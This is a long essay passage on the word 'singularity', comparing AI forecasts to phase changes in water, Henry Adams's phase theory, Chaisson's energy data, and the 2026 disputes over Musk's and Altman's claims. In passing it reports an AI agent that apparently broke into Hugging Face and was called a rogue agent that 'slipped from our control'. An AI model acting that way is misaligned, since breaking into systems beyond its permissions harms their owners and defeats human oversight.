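Water often stays liquid below 0 °C, because freezing has to start with a small crystal and small crystals are unstable. A crystal of radius $r$ changes the free energy (roughly, the energy that matters at a fixed temperature) by

$$\Delta E = 4\pi r^2 \sigma - \tfrac{4}{3}\pi r^3 g$$

where $\sigma$ is the cost of each unit of surface and $g$ is the gain from each unit of volume that freezes. This is the same contest between surface and volume that sets the critical mass of uranium. The energy rises until $r = 2\sigma/g$ and falls after that, so smaller crystals tend to melt and larger ones grow. At −10 °C the critical radius is about 5 nanometers. Dust helps crystals reach that size, but very clean water can stay liquid for a long time, and tiny droplets can get down to about −38 °C.

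Suppose a freezer cools a clean bottle of water to −10 °C and the water is still liquid. Someone taps the bottle and a crystal forms. Ice spreads through the water in seconds and releases heat, which warms the mixture to 0 °C by the time about an eighth of it has frozen. The freezer then freezes the rest and cools the ice back to −10 °C. Warming the ice to −9 °C will not turn it back into liquid, because ice melts at 0 °C.

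| Temperature | While cooling | While warming again |
|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | Liquid | Liquid |
| −5 °C | Liquid | Ice |
| −15 °C | Ice | Ice |

At −5 °C, a bottle of water can be liquid or frozen, depending on its history. This is an example of hysteresis, in which reversing a condition does not immediately reverse the change it caused.

### Henry Adams's phases of thought

The American historian Henry Adams applied phase changes to history half a century before Ulam's memoir of von Neumann. *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (Adams, 1909) treats human thought as a single substance that passes, like water, from one phase to the next at critical points. Pressure, temperature and volume determine the state of water. For thought, Adams replaces pressure with Attraction, the pull that nature's forces exert on the mind, and temperature with Acceleration, but he keeps the name Volume.

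His phases run as follows:

- In the Religious Phase, people saw a reflection of themselves in nature as an unseen power. It lasted from the beginnings of human thought until about 1600.
- The Mechanical Phase began with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes and lasted until about 1900.
- The Electric Phase followed the dynamo and the discovery of radium.
- The Ethereal Phase would come last. Adams named it after the ether, the medium that physicists then thought carried light. In it, thought would deal only with itself, as pure mathematics and metaphysics.

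To date the phases, Adams needed a rule for how fast thought speeds up. He first tried a comet that swung around the Sun in 1843, and found two problems. The comet's curve implied that humanity had already passed its closest approach and was on its way out, and the comet also gained speed much too slowly. By any scientific measure, he wrote, society's power had grown a thousandfold between 1800 and 1900. (World coal output, the measure he mentions for the steam age, grew less than a hundredfold.) So he turned to electricity and a "law of squares," in which the average motion of each phase is the square of the one before. Applied to time, this means that each phase lasts for the square root of the previous one's length in years:

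$$90{,}000 \;\to\; 300 \;\to\; 17.3 \;\to\; 4.2$$

The 300-year length of the Mechanical Phase determines the lengths of the other phases. The Electric Phase would end in 1917, and the Ethereal Phase would bring thought to "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921.

Adams also gives a later date of about 2025 for the end of the last phase, which assumes that the Mechanical Phase lasted another hundred years. He calls the difference negligible, but although the length of the last phase barely changes, its date moves by about a century. He also considers that the Mechanical Phase might have ended around 1870, when the dynamo came into use, but does not work out how this would change the later dates.

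| End of the Mechanical Phase | Length of the Electric Phase | Length of the Ethereal Phase | Limit of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 16.4 years | 4.1 years | 1890 |
| 1900 | 17.3 years | 4.2 years | 1921 |
| 2000 | 20 years | 4.5 years | 2024 or 2025 |

The first assumption implies that thought had reached its limit almost twenty years before he wrote the essay. The forecast amounts to adding 20 to 25 years to whatever date one picks for the end of the Mechanical Phase, so it is not impressive that one version falls in the middle of the present excitement about AI.

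A worse problem is that the square root of a length of time depends on the unit, whereas a law of nature must give the same result in any unit. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, so the Electric Phase would have lasted five years and ended in 1905. Three hundred years is also three centuries, whose square root is about 1.7 centuries, so the Electric Phase would last until about 2073.

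The rule doesn't lead to a limit either. If you keep taking square roots, the phases last 17.3 years, 4.2, 2.0, 1.4, 1.2 and so on. They approach one year but never get shorter than that, so the series can continue forever. Adams's series ends in 1921 because he had no more phases to include.

A rule that divides each phase's length by a fixed number avoids both problems. *Potential Economic and Energy Indicators of Inflection in Complexity* considers such a rule, with a divisor of 1,000. Life began about five billion years ago, humans about five million years ago and technological civilization about five thousand years ago. The next two phases would last five years and then two days, and the sequence would end within a few years. According to the article, history probably won't follow this sequence, because two days is too short to develop and test any new technology and natural resources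 are limited.

Adams was unsure what would come after the last phase. Human thought might settle into a long stationary period, like the one the philosopher John Stuart Mill had foreseen. Or, if people gained control of cosmic forces, the results might be "as surprising as the change of water to vapor." The second possibility is close to what later writers meant by a technological singularity, though it involves no intelligent machines.

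### What Gibbs's rule states

Adams took his title from the American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs, who published the phase rule in the 1870s. It says that

$$F = C - P + 2$$

where $C$ is the number of independent chemical components, $P$ is the number of phases present together, and $F$ is the number of conditions, such as temperature and pressure, that an experimenter can change independently without losing one of the phases.

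Pure water has one component. When only liquid is present, $F$ is 2, so temperature and pressure can vary independently within limits. When ice and liquid are both present, $F$ is 1, and the pressure determines the temperature. When ice, liquid and vapor are all present, $F$ is 0, so they can exist together only at 0.01 °C and about 0.6 percent of ordinary air pressure.

The rule comes from counting. Describing the composition of each phase takes $C - 1$ numbers, and temperature and pressure add two more, for a total of $P(C-1) + 2$. At equilibrium, no component tends to move from one phase to another, which gives $C(P-1)$ equations. Subtracting the number of equations from the total gives Gibbs's formula.

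Gibbs's phase rule applies to systems in equilibrium, where nothing is changing. It doesn't determine how long a phase lasts or which one comes next, so the square-root rule has no basis in Gibbs. Adams also claims that a solution has as many phases as it has components, although he had just described ice, water and vapor as three phases of one substance.

Adams knew that he was stretching the idea. He wrote of Gibbs that "his Phase was not the Phase of History," offered his calculation "merely for the amusement of guessing," and left it to physicists to find the formula and assign values to the variables. Historians disagree about how seriously he meant such work. Burich (1987), in *Henry Adams, the Second Law of Thermodynamics, and the Course of History*, describes the standard view, which William Jordy set out in 1952, that Adams distorted and misunderstood the science, especially in a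 later essay on the tendency of heat to spread out. A few historians have suggested that Adams was deliberately carrying the determinism of his time to an absurd conclusion. Burich also points out that Adams had read widely in physical chemistry, the field to which the phase rule belongs. Whether or not he was joking, nobody could use his essay on phase to check whether thought was near a critical point, because it provides no way to measure Attraction, one of its three control variables.

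### Maxwell's singular points

James Clerk Maxwell applied the word "singular" to human affairs 36 years before Adams's essay. In *Essay on Determinism and Free Will*, he discussed whether physics supports the view that everything is determined in advance. He used "singular points" for states in which an influence too small for any finite being to take into account can have enormous results. Besides the balanced rock and the spark in the forest, his examples include a spore that blights all the potatoes, a scruple that stops a man from doing what he wants, and "the little word which sets the world a fighting." He thought that everything above a certain rank has singular points, "the higher the rank the more of them."

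These singular points involve no infinity and no failure of theory, since physicists understand perfectly well why a balanced rock falls.

Supercooled water, which stays liquid below its freezing point, holds energy that a tiny disturbance can release, as does a dry forest or a rock on a ledge. The image of a threshold tends to blur the difference between when a change becomes possible and when it happens. A chemist can be certain that a bottle of water passed its freezing point an hour ago without knowing when it will freeze. Similarly, if computers were already powerful enough for superintelligence and only one idea was missing, the transition could come suddenly and for a minor reason, and a graph of computing power would look normal that day.

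Maxwell's examples also show the risk of explaining events in hindsight. A word can start a war only if the countries are already close to fighting, and even then many words start nothing. When a war does begin, people blame the word that set it off because it came last.

### Brin's phase shift and Vinge's symptoms

In the 1998 debate that Robin Hanson organized, the physicist and novelist David Brin listed three possible futures. Humanity might destroy itself, or retreat into a more traditional society that discourages risky exploration. Or it might achieve some kind of singularity, "or at least a phase shift, to a higher and more knowledgeable society." The words "at least" make the phase shift the milder option, and Brin expected the new society to have problems of its own. (In physics, a "phase shift" is a change in the timing of a wave. Brin evidently meant a phase transition.)

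The phrase "phase shift" doesn't come with a way to recognize the threshold or a control variable, and without a control variable it means little more than "big change." Johansen and Sornette's "change of regime" was equally vague, though they at least had data on what was growing.

Vinge's replies in the same debate come closer to supplying what is missing, although he didn't describe them in these terms. He thought that the probable link between powerful computers and superhuman intelligence was a good reason to pay special attention to trends in hardware. That makes computing power his control variable. He also named symptoms to watch for:

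- Engineers would begin to build the largest software systems by biological, unpredictable methods, and within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in terms of animals.
- The most effective research organizations would not suffer from crippling shortages of scientists and engineers.
- Unemployment caused by technology would persist, rather than moving people from one kind of work to another.

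Vinge also described the opposite possibility, that the usefulness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of computing power would then add the same small amount of usefulness, large projects would keep failing, and there would be no threshold to cross. He didn't claim that this was true, and admitted that he had no measure of how useful software is.

The first predicted sign appeared roughly on time. Around 2012, neural networks, which are loosely modeled on brain cells and learn from examples, overtook hand-designed methods for recognizing images. The prediction was respectable, but it is weak evidence of a coming phase change, because neural networks might have become useful and then stopped improving well short of human ability. Similarly, water that has cooled from 20 °C to 5 °C is closer to freezing but may never freeze.

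Brin's version has an advantage over Vinge's because it concerns a society. In a phase transition, the parts stay the same but their collective behavior changes, as might happen if people and existing machines began to work together in a new way. A superintelligent machine would be a new part, or in Gibbs's terms a new component, so introducing one would be more like adding salt to water than cooling it.

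### Energy flow as a control variable

Freezing is also an odd model for a society, because a society is never in equilibrium. It has to take in energy all the time, as living things do. Such systems can also change suddenly. If you heat a thin layer of liquid from below, heat at first passes through it while the liquid stays still. When the temperature difference between bottom and top becomes large enough, the liquid starts to circulate in a regular pattern of cells, and heat gets through faster. For water 5 millimeters deep between two metal plates at room temperature, the threshold is a difference of about 1 °C. Doubling the depth reduces the threshold to about an eighth of that.

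*A Potential Simple Analogous Heat Flow System to Explore Big History's Singularity* compares the long-term trend in history to a flow of heat. It draws on work suggesting that the second law of thermodynamics, under which total disorder increases, may drive the growth of complexity, because patterns that form far from equilibrium produce disorder faster. This comparison fits better than Adams's because its control variable is a flow that people can measure.

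The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson has collected the most data on such flows. In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities* (2012), he measures complexity by energy rate density, the energy that passes through a system each second divided by the system's mass. He gives his figures in ergs per second per gram, and the table converts some of them to watts per kilogram.

| System | Watts per kilogram |
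|---|---|
| The Milky Way | 0.00001 |
| The Sun | 0.0002 |
| Highly evolved plants | About 1 |
| Human body | 2 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Laptop computer | 28 |
| Human society, world average | 50 |
| Human society, most developed countries | 200 |
| F-35 fighter aircraft | 8,200 |

The Sun ranks far below a person because it gives off very little energy per kilogram. It is bright only because it has so much mass.

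The figures generally rise in the order in which the systems appeared, and the rise gets faster. For societies, Chaisson estimates 3 watts per kilogram for hunter-gatherers 300,000 years ago, 10 for the first farmers 10,000 years ago and 50 for early industrial societies about two centuries ago. On these numbers, the doubling time for energy use per kilogram fell from roughly 170,000 years before farming to 4,000 years between farming and industrialization, and to 100 years since then.

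He concludes that a technological singularity is real and close, but "neither more nor less significant than many other earlier singularities." He uses "singularity" for any major milestone in evolution, including the first stars, the origin of life, the first multicellular organisms, and language. He thinks it would be quite ordinary for new forms of complexity to replace humans as the most complex systems known.

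Energy rate density is a doubtful measure of complexity. In a published reply to the chapter, Theodore Modis calls it the best attempt he has seen to quantify complexity, but says that nobody will accept that a jet engine is a thousand times as complex as a mammal. The result also depends on which mass one divides by. Chaisson uses the mass of the machine for an aircraft but only the mass of the people for a society, because he considers the flow of energy through the human network to be what matters. Including everything people have built, which weighs roughly a trillion tonnes, would put society at about 0.02 watts per kilogram, well below a plant.

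The figures for computers are the most relevant to superintelligence, and they hardly support Chaisson. He gives 32 watts per kilogram for a Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s, 20 for a desktop of 1990 and 28 for a recent laptop. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip rose about a hundred-thousandfold, an increase his measure does not reflect.

### Whether a smooth curve rules out a jump

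Eden calls Chaisson's theory a powerful counterargument to the idea of a technological singularity. He reads Chaisson as accepting that change is accelerating and that superintelligence will emerge, but rejecting the discontinuity. Two separate claims by Chaisson could support this reading: that the coming step is no more important than earlier ones, and that differences among complex systems are only of degree, "not of kind."

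Superintelligence could be a phase change even if it follows earlier transitions, such as the origin of life. Water that has condensed from steam can later freeze, and the freezing is still a phase change. Ranking superintelligence with the origin of life also treats it as a major transition.

The problem with the second claim is that a control variable can change smoothly while the system it controls changes abruptly. A thermometer in a cooling bottle shows a difference of degree even as the liquid turns solid, which is a clear difference of kind. If energy rate density is a control variable for history, we would expect it to rise smoothly whether or not a jump was coming. To rule out a jump, Chaisson would need a smooth record of something that a phase change would alter, such as who makes the important decisions.

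Chaisson also takes some comfort from earlier milestones, which he says led to coexistence, as when galaxies produced stars and when plants and animals adapted to each other's benefit. He writes that people and machines might coexist too, but in the same chapter he says that evolution has few winners and mostly losers. He admits that his data cannot settle whether machines will displace people, but he thinks we neither should nor could halt the machines' growth, because the rise in energy flow is natural. That doesn't follow from a long-term trend either, since the trend is an average over many systems, most of which died out.

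### Finding the threshold and going back

A phase change is a more encouraging model than a black hole. It suggests that people might predict the threshold, study the new phase once it exists, and return to the old one with some effort, though each of these is possible only under certain conditions.

Chemists know the freezing point of water because they have frozen it many times. Calculating it from the behavior of molecules is much harder, and some widely used computer models of water put it more than 50 °C too low. For a transition that happens only once, forecasters have no earlier cases to learn from. They would have to rely on theory or on the warning signs that precede a continuous transition, and nobody knows whether the arrival of superintelligence would be continuous.

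Physicists can study a new phase because much carries over from the old one. Ice has the same molecules as water, and energy is conserved when water freezes. This fits Vinge's statement that new models must replace the old ones, but people living after a technological singularity would be part of the system that had changed, whereas physicists study ice from outside.

Reversing an abrupt change can take much more than undoing the last step that led to it. In the late 1960s, fertilizer and sewage turned Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands from clear to murky. Cutting the phosphorus to the level at which the water had turned murky was not enough, because the murky water kept out plants that would have helped clear it. The lake recovered only in the 1990s, when the phosphorus was far lower. Similarly, if a society came to depend on AI, lock-in could make a restriction that would have prevented the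 dependence too weak to end it.

Some changes do not reverse at any temperature. Egg white sets when its proteins unfold and tangle together, and it stays set when the egg cools. A writer who compares superintelligence to freezing water therefore assumes that the change can be reversed, which the comparison cannot establish.

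## Disputes over the word, from 1998 to the claims of July 2026

Some people who took the technological singularity seriously wanted to rename it, including Peter McCluskey, who took part in the 1998 debate that Robin Hanson organized. He thought the idea was useful because it jolts people out of expecting the future to continue in a straight line, and he wanted them to expect an S-curve instead. But he thought the mathematical overtones of "singularity" pushed people with apocalyptic leanings toward expecting a square wave, which jumps vertically from one level to another. He hoped it wasn't too late to change the name, and suggested "the transcendence" or "the transcension."

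Vinge conceded that "singularity" wrongly implies infinity. He said he liked "the transcendence," but noted that people sometimes associate it with religious transformations. "The transcension" had a further problem, because Anders Sandberg was already using it for the version of the idea he considered most dangerous, the one that tempts people to stop thinking.

Damien Broderick called the singularity "the Spike," the title of his 1997 book, because a graph of accelerating progress looks like one. The name conveys speed without implying infinity. But a spike in a share price or on a seismograph usually comes down again, which isn't what Broderick meant, and an exponential curve doesn't look like a spike on a logarithmic scale.

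### Templeton's blind corner

Brad Templeton, an internet publisher who had issued one of Vinge's novels in hypertext, thought the concept important but objected to the word. Templeton (2004), in *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, argued that Vinge's singularity contains no break. He compared it to the origin of language. Our ancestors before speech could not have understood poetry however long it was explained to them, yet nobody can point to the second when a language capable of Shakespeare arose. He concluded that the term is wrong for people who know the mathematics and meaningless to those who don't.

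Templeton mentions that mathematicians also count a sharp corner in a graph as a singularity, a much milder kind than writers usually have in mind. For example, the function $|t|$, the distance of $t$ from zero, falls by 1 each year until year 0 and then rises by 1 each year. A forecaster in year 0 who extends the earlier trend expects −1 the following year and gets +1, although nothing has become infinite and the graph has no gap. This is close to what Vinge said he meant in 1998, a place where a smooth, simple model fails. It still doesn't answer Templeton's objection, because a corner happens at an instant, unlike the origin of language.

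He wanted an image like a blind corner on a road, which drivers can't see around until they get there. He admitted that this image leaves out the acceleration and asked readers for something better.

| Suggestion | What it conveys | What it leaves out or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The transcendence | A higher state, without infinity | Sounds religious |
| The Spike | Acceleration | Suggests a fall afterward |
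| Blind corner | A continuous path with a limited view | No acceleration |
| Technological phase change | New rules, which can take hold in some places before others | No control variable |
| Tipping point | A small trigger that people identify only afterward | Nothing about intelligence or the limits of foresight |

The last two came from Templeton's readers. Another reader, Brian Atkins, defended the old word. He wrote that if a machine improved itself fast enough, people could look back and identify "75.8 hours in 2018 when things changed." On a meter-wide chart of a century, 75.8 hours would take up less than a tenth of a millimeter, so the change would look like a corner even though it was continuous. Whether the word fits therefore depends partly on how fast the transition turns out to be.

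A reader called Steve gave the most practical reasons for keeping "singularity." He said the word was established, people could pronounce it, and no one else was using it for anything similar. People who didn't know the mathematics could learn it, or probably didn't care about the subject. He also liked the capital letter and definite article in "the Singularity," which Templeton disliked because he thought there had been several singularities before.

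Steve was writing in January 2006, and the word became more established after that. Kurzweil had used it in the title of his 2005 book, and in 2008 he helped found Singularity University, an education company. Yudkowsky's research organization had called itself the Singularity Institute since 2000. It was one of the few groups to give up the word, selling the name to Singularity University in 2012 and becoming the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013.

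### Hassabis's foothills

By the spring of 2026, people in the technology business were using the word casually. In *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026), a transcript from a conference of the payments company Stripe, the host said that his company had "kind of arbitrarily decided" that the singularity began on 1 January, which made it day 119. Altman answered that it did feel like a takeoff and that he wouldn't fight the date. He said that AI models, especially for writing code, had become really good around the turn of the year. Counting days since the singularity began is reasonable if the word means an era, but it doesn't fit the black hole analogy, because a traveler's path in a black hole ends at the singularity.

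Demis Hassabis, who then ran the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, was more cautious. Shivam reports in *AI singularity explained* that on 20 May, after Google's annual developer conference, Hassabis placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity." He described the progress of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, as a dress rehearsal. He evidently meant that something very large was close but not yet here. Marcus, who rejected the later claims by Musk and Altman, called Hassabis's claim "safer."

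The image of foothills reverses the main feature of a black hole, which is that falling in takes no effort and nobody can stop once past the horizon. Climbing a mountain takes effort, and a climber can stop. Walkers in the foothills can also often see the summit, which doesn't suit an unknowable future.

The foothills analogy fits the graph of a quantity that becomes infinite in finite time, because the graph rises gently for a long way before it turns steep. But an ordinary exponential looks like this from every point, as Kevin Kelly argued, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that feeling you are at a critical point is therefore very bad evidence that you are at one.

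### Musk and Altman inside the singularity

On 22 July, Musk posted, "We are in the Singularity." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he was responding to a post about recent advances in AI, including the attack on Hugging Face. *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, 2026) quotes a slightly longer version from about a week later, "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." Being superhuman at many things is too weak a reason for the claim, because pocket calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for half a century, and Good's argument needs a machine that is superhuman at designing machines.

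In an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July, Altman said, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports that he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment over lunch "in a very not-serious way," and that he expected it to be "hugely positive." Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Altman was thinking about what to do next for the first time in more than a decade.

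Musk and Altman could not have meant the physics literally, because nobody can be in a gravitational singularity. A person can be inside an event horizon, and although neither man mentioned one in July 2026, a generous reader might take them to mean that. This reading would fit Musk's post of February 2025, which put us on the horizon, and Altman's essay of that June, which put us past it. Altman also can't have meant a limit on foresight, because he was predicting that the result would be wonderful.

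The news reports had to supply a meaning themselves, and they chose different ones:

| Report | What the singularity is |
|---|---|
| ABC News | AI can improve itself, and its rapid progress may be hard to control |
| Quiroz-Gutierrez | AI surpasses humans |
| The Week | People can no longer keep up with how quickly AI improves itself |
| Live Science | People can't predict how the technology will advance |
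| Axios | Machines begin to accelerate their own evolution |

Whether Altman's sentence is true could depend on which of these definitions is used. The last definition is the easiest to satisfy, because AI was already helping with AI research in 2026. The Live Science definition looks harder to satisfy. Shivam cites METR's finding that in March 2024 AI agents could complete, about half the time, tasks that would take a human expert about four minutes, and that by early 2026 this had risen to roughly twelve hours. That growth is extremely fast, but it amounts to a doubling about every three months, a trend that forecasters can extend.

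Shivam also reports some figures that allow a rough test for a finite-time singularity. Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to its next leading model, then 73. Each gap is about 0.4 times the one before. If that had continued, the next gaps would have been 29 days, 12 days, 5 days and so on, which add up to about

$$73 \times \frac{0.4}{1-0.4} \approx 49 \text{ days}$$

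Anthropic would have released infinitely many models by late March 2026. Instead, the gap averaged roughly 60 days over 2026. (Release dates are a poor measure of progress in any case, because companies choose what counts as a new version partly for marketing.)

### Objections without a shared definition

Marcus complained that, so far as he knew, none of the chief executives had defined the singularity and nobody but him had asked them to. He therefore tried several definitions in turn:

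- Technology has escaped human control. He denied it, since people could still switch the systems off.
- People merge with machines through brain implants and become much smarter, a version he takes from an interview with Kurzweil. This clearly hadn't happened.
- Nobody can see into the future any more. He didn't think we were there yet.
- A machine far surpasses every human intellectual activity, as in Good's essay. He called the idea that we had reached this "laughable."

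For the last one, he used ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, including writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay and making a Nobel-caliber discovery. By his count, AI could do at most two of them.

This answers a vague claim well because it doesn't depend on choosing the right definition. Some of his other evidence is less relevant. He points out that companies were rehiring people and that the promised age of abundance hadn't arrived, but neither is part of what Good or Vinge described, and an economy could take years to react to a superhuman machine. A count of tasks also goes out of date quickly. In September, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

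Several of the people who responded to Altman in Business Insider, whose comments Shivam reports, assumed their own definitions of the singularity. The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been met, because he had recently said that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. The two statements conflict if the singularity requires AI to run its own research, but Altman could believe both if it is a long transition that has just begun. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy said that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity," which rules out the loosest sense of the word but does not show that Altman was wrong to use it.

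James Barrat, an author and longtime critic of AI development, was the only respondent who agreed with Altman, but he may not have meant the same thing. Barrat thought the Hugging Face attack showed that AI had "slipped from our control," while Altman was describing something he had waited for all his life. The research director Brian Jackson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that losing control would be only part of the singularity. The AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself, and neither had happened. The economist Ajay Agrawal also stressed goals, saying that AI systems "do not want anything."

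Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, appears on both sides. Shivam includes him among four leaders who made declarations in 2026, because he said in March that artificial general intelligence, or AI with human-level ability in all areas, had effectively arrived. The Week lists him among the skeptics because he dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up." Huang can hold both views if human-level AI is a milestone that may come before the singularity, which is how Shivam says people usually treat it.

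### Whether the term ever had a precise meaning

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), reply to Altman that the term "has a precise meaning." They take that meaning from Vinge's 1993 essay and give it two features: a system that repeatedly improves itself, and machine intelligence that exceeds human intelligence.

On the first feature, they explain that training fixes the billions of numbers inside a language model, and that using the model doesn't change them. The model that broke into Hugging Face was the same afterward, so it doesn't learn from what it does, but Good's loop doesn't need it to. His machines design other machines, and a fixed model could in principle help design a better successor. They make a stronger point when they say that people still start every training run and every round of engineering.

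On the second feature, they argue that there is no single scale of intelligence for ranking people and machines. AI greatly exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do, so the question of which is more intelligent "does not compute." If they are right, half of their precise definition has no clear meaning. This objection is more serious for Vinge than for Altman, because it implies that no future machine could meet the definition either. A partial reply is that a machine better than every person at every intellectual task would be more intelligent on any scale, although such a machine may be a long way off.

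Vinge's usage was broader than their definition. In 1993 he thought superhuman intelligence might also arise from computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvements to the human brain. By 1998 Sandberg had distinguished three meanings of the word.

Shivam similarly argues that Altman's remark was really "a claim about a word." In Shivam's account, the old meaning included a machine that improves its own successor without human direction, a threshold people can check: "Either a system is doing this, or it isn't." Another of his examples shows why this may be too simple. Anthropic gave a research problem in AI safety to a group of Claude agents, which closed 97 percent of a performance gap, compared with the 23 percent that two human researchers had closed in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the rules for scoring it. Whether the agents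 did the research themselves therefore depends on the definition, which would have to specify how much human direction is too much.

### The case for a gradual sense

A singularity that takes years has precedents. Templeton's example, language, developed gradually, and he argued in 2006 that people living after such a change might not be sure when it had happened. Vinge expected a fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which he thought would be much safer. Historians don't name a day when the Industrial Revolution began, though someone working in a cotton mill in 1800 was certainly living through it.

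The speed Altman describes is therefore easy to defend, but his timing is harder to defend, at least in Vinge's terms, because Vinge's transition begins when superhuman intelligence exists and Altman announced it while people still directed the research. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that if the transition is gradual, each new ability of AI could be treated as further evidence that it has arrived. A historian of the Industrial Revolution can point to coal, factories and wages, and would have to give up the term if those had not changed. Altman would need to name similar changes whose absence would count against his claim.

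Words also outgrow their original meanings, often without harm. In 1998 Broderick wrote that people who postponed thinking about the Spike would lose the chance to keep their "hands on the reins," then remarked that an old metaphor still ruled his thoughts. Readers would not have taken the phrase as a claim about horses. If "singularity" has become an ordinary word for a great change in history, a physicist who objects that nobody can stand inside one misunderstands how people use it.

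But a word can keep part of its old meaning. "Revolution" came into politics from astronomy, where it means a circuit that brings a planet back to its starting point. In *On Revolution* (1963), the philosopher Hannah Arendt pointed out that the English used the word for the restoration of the monarchy in 1660. By the end of the eighteenth century it meant a new beginning, almost the opposite. Arendt thought the word still carried the astronomical idea of a motion that no human power can resist.

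Something similar may be happening to "singularity." *Is This the Singularity?*, an essay from the autumn of 2026, starts with the physics of black holes and allows that Vinge may not have intended a strict analogy. It then asks whether we are reaching "that point of no return." That idea belongs to the horizon, and nothing in the essay's earlier account of the singularity's physics would justify applying it to AI. The essay's evidence consists of mathematical results and safety incidents. Axios likewise reports that the loop of self-improvement is incomplete and that people still choose the goals, but ends by saying that AI's leading developers increasingly believe the "event horizon is already behind us."

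The word becomes less precise as its use spreads. *The Singularity Has Arrived*, an article in the Australian church magazine Insights, credits astrophysics for the name and asks whether society has already crossed a "cultural singularity." As evidence, it cites governments rewriting laws and universities redesigning how they assess students. Those changes are real, but governments and universities made similar ones in response to the internet.

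### What borrowed physics adds

A technical word might impress people who don't understand it, though Templeton assumed it would be useless to them. In 2012 the Swedish mathematician Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of two pieces of research from their published summaries. He added a sentence to one summary with an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense there. Readers tended to rate that research higher, except those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine. Eriksson tested equations, not single words, so this is only indirect evidence about "singularity."

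The word also gains authority from who uses it. Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, argues that the singularity is the "guiding metaphysical desire" behind the push for general AI, and that AI development helps to establish business corporations as the seat of authority in society. The argument is about the whole story that companies tell about the future, and the physics is a small part of that story. Still, the wording of the July statements fits the argument, because saying that we are in the singularity describes a condition, like the weather, and leaves out the companies that are building the machines. Riemer and Peter make the same complaint about the phrase "agent going rogue," which in their view blames the technology and excuses OpenAI's engineering.

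The computer scientist Jon Crowcroft told Live Science that the hype rests on a deliberate confusion of the singularity with human-level AI and with uploading minds into computers. He offers no evidence that the confusion is deliberate. Altman had been discussing the subject with colleagues for a decade, and enthusiasm would explain his remark equally well.

Some people in the AI industry describe the same prospect without the word "singularity." In July 2026 more than 1,100 researchers, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development. Shivam reports that they wanted this option in case automated AI research began to compound faster than institutions could follow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers "the AI exponential," according to Axios. That term is also mathematical and doesn't refer to superintelligence,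 but it implies exponential growth, which measurements could contradict.
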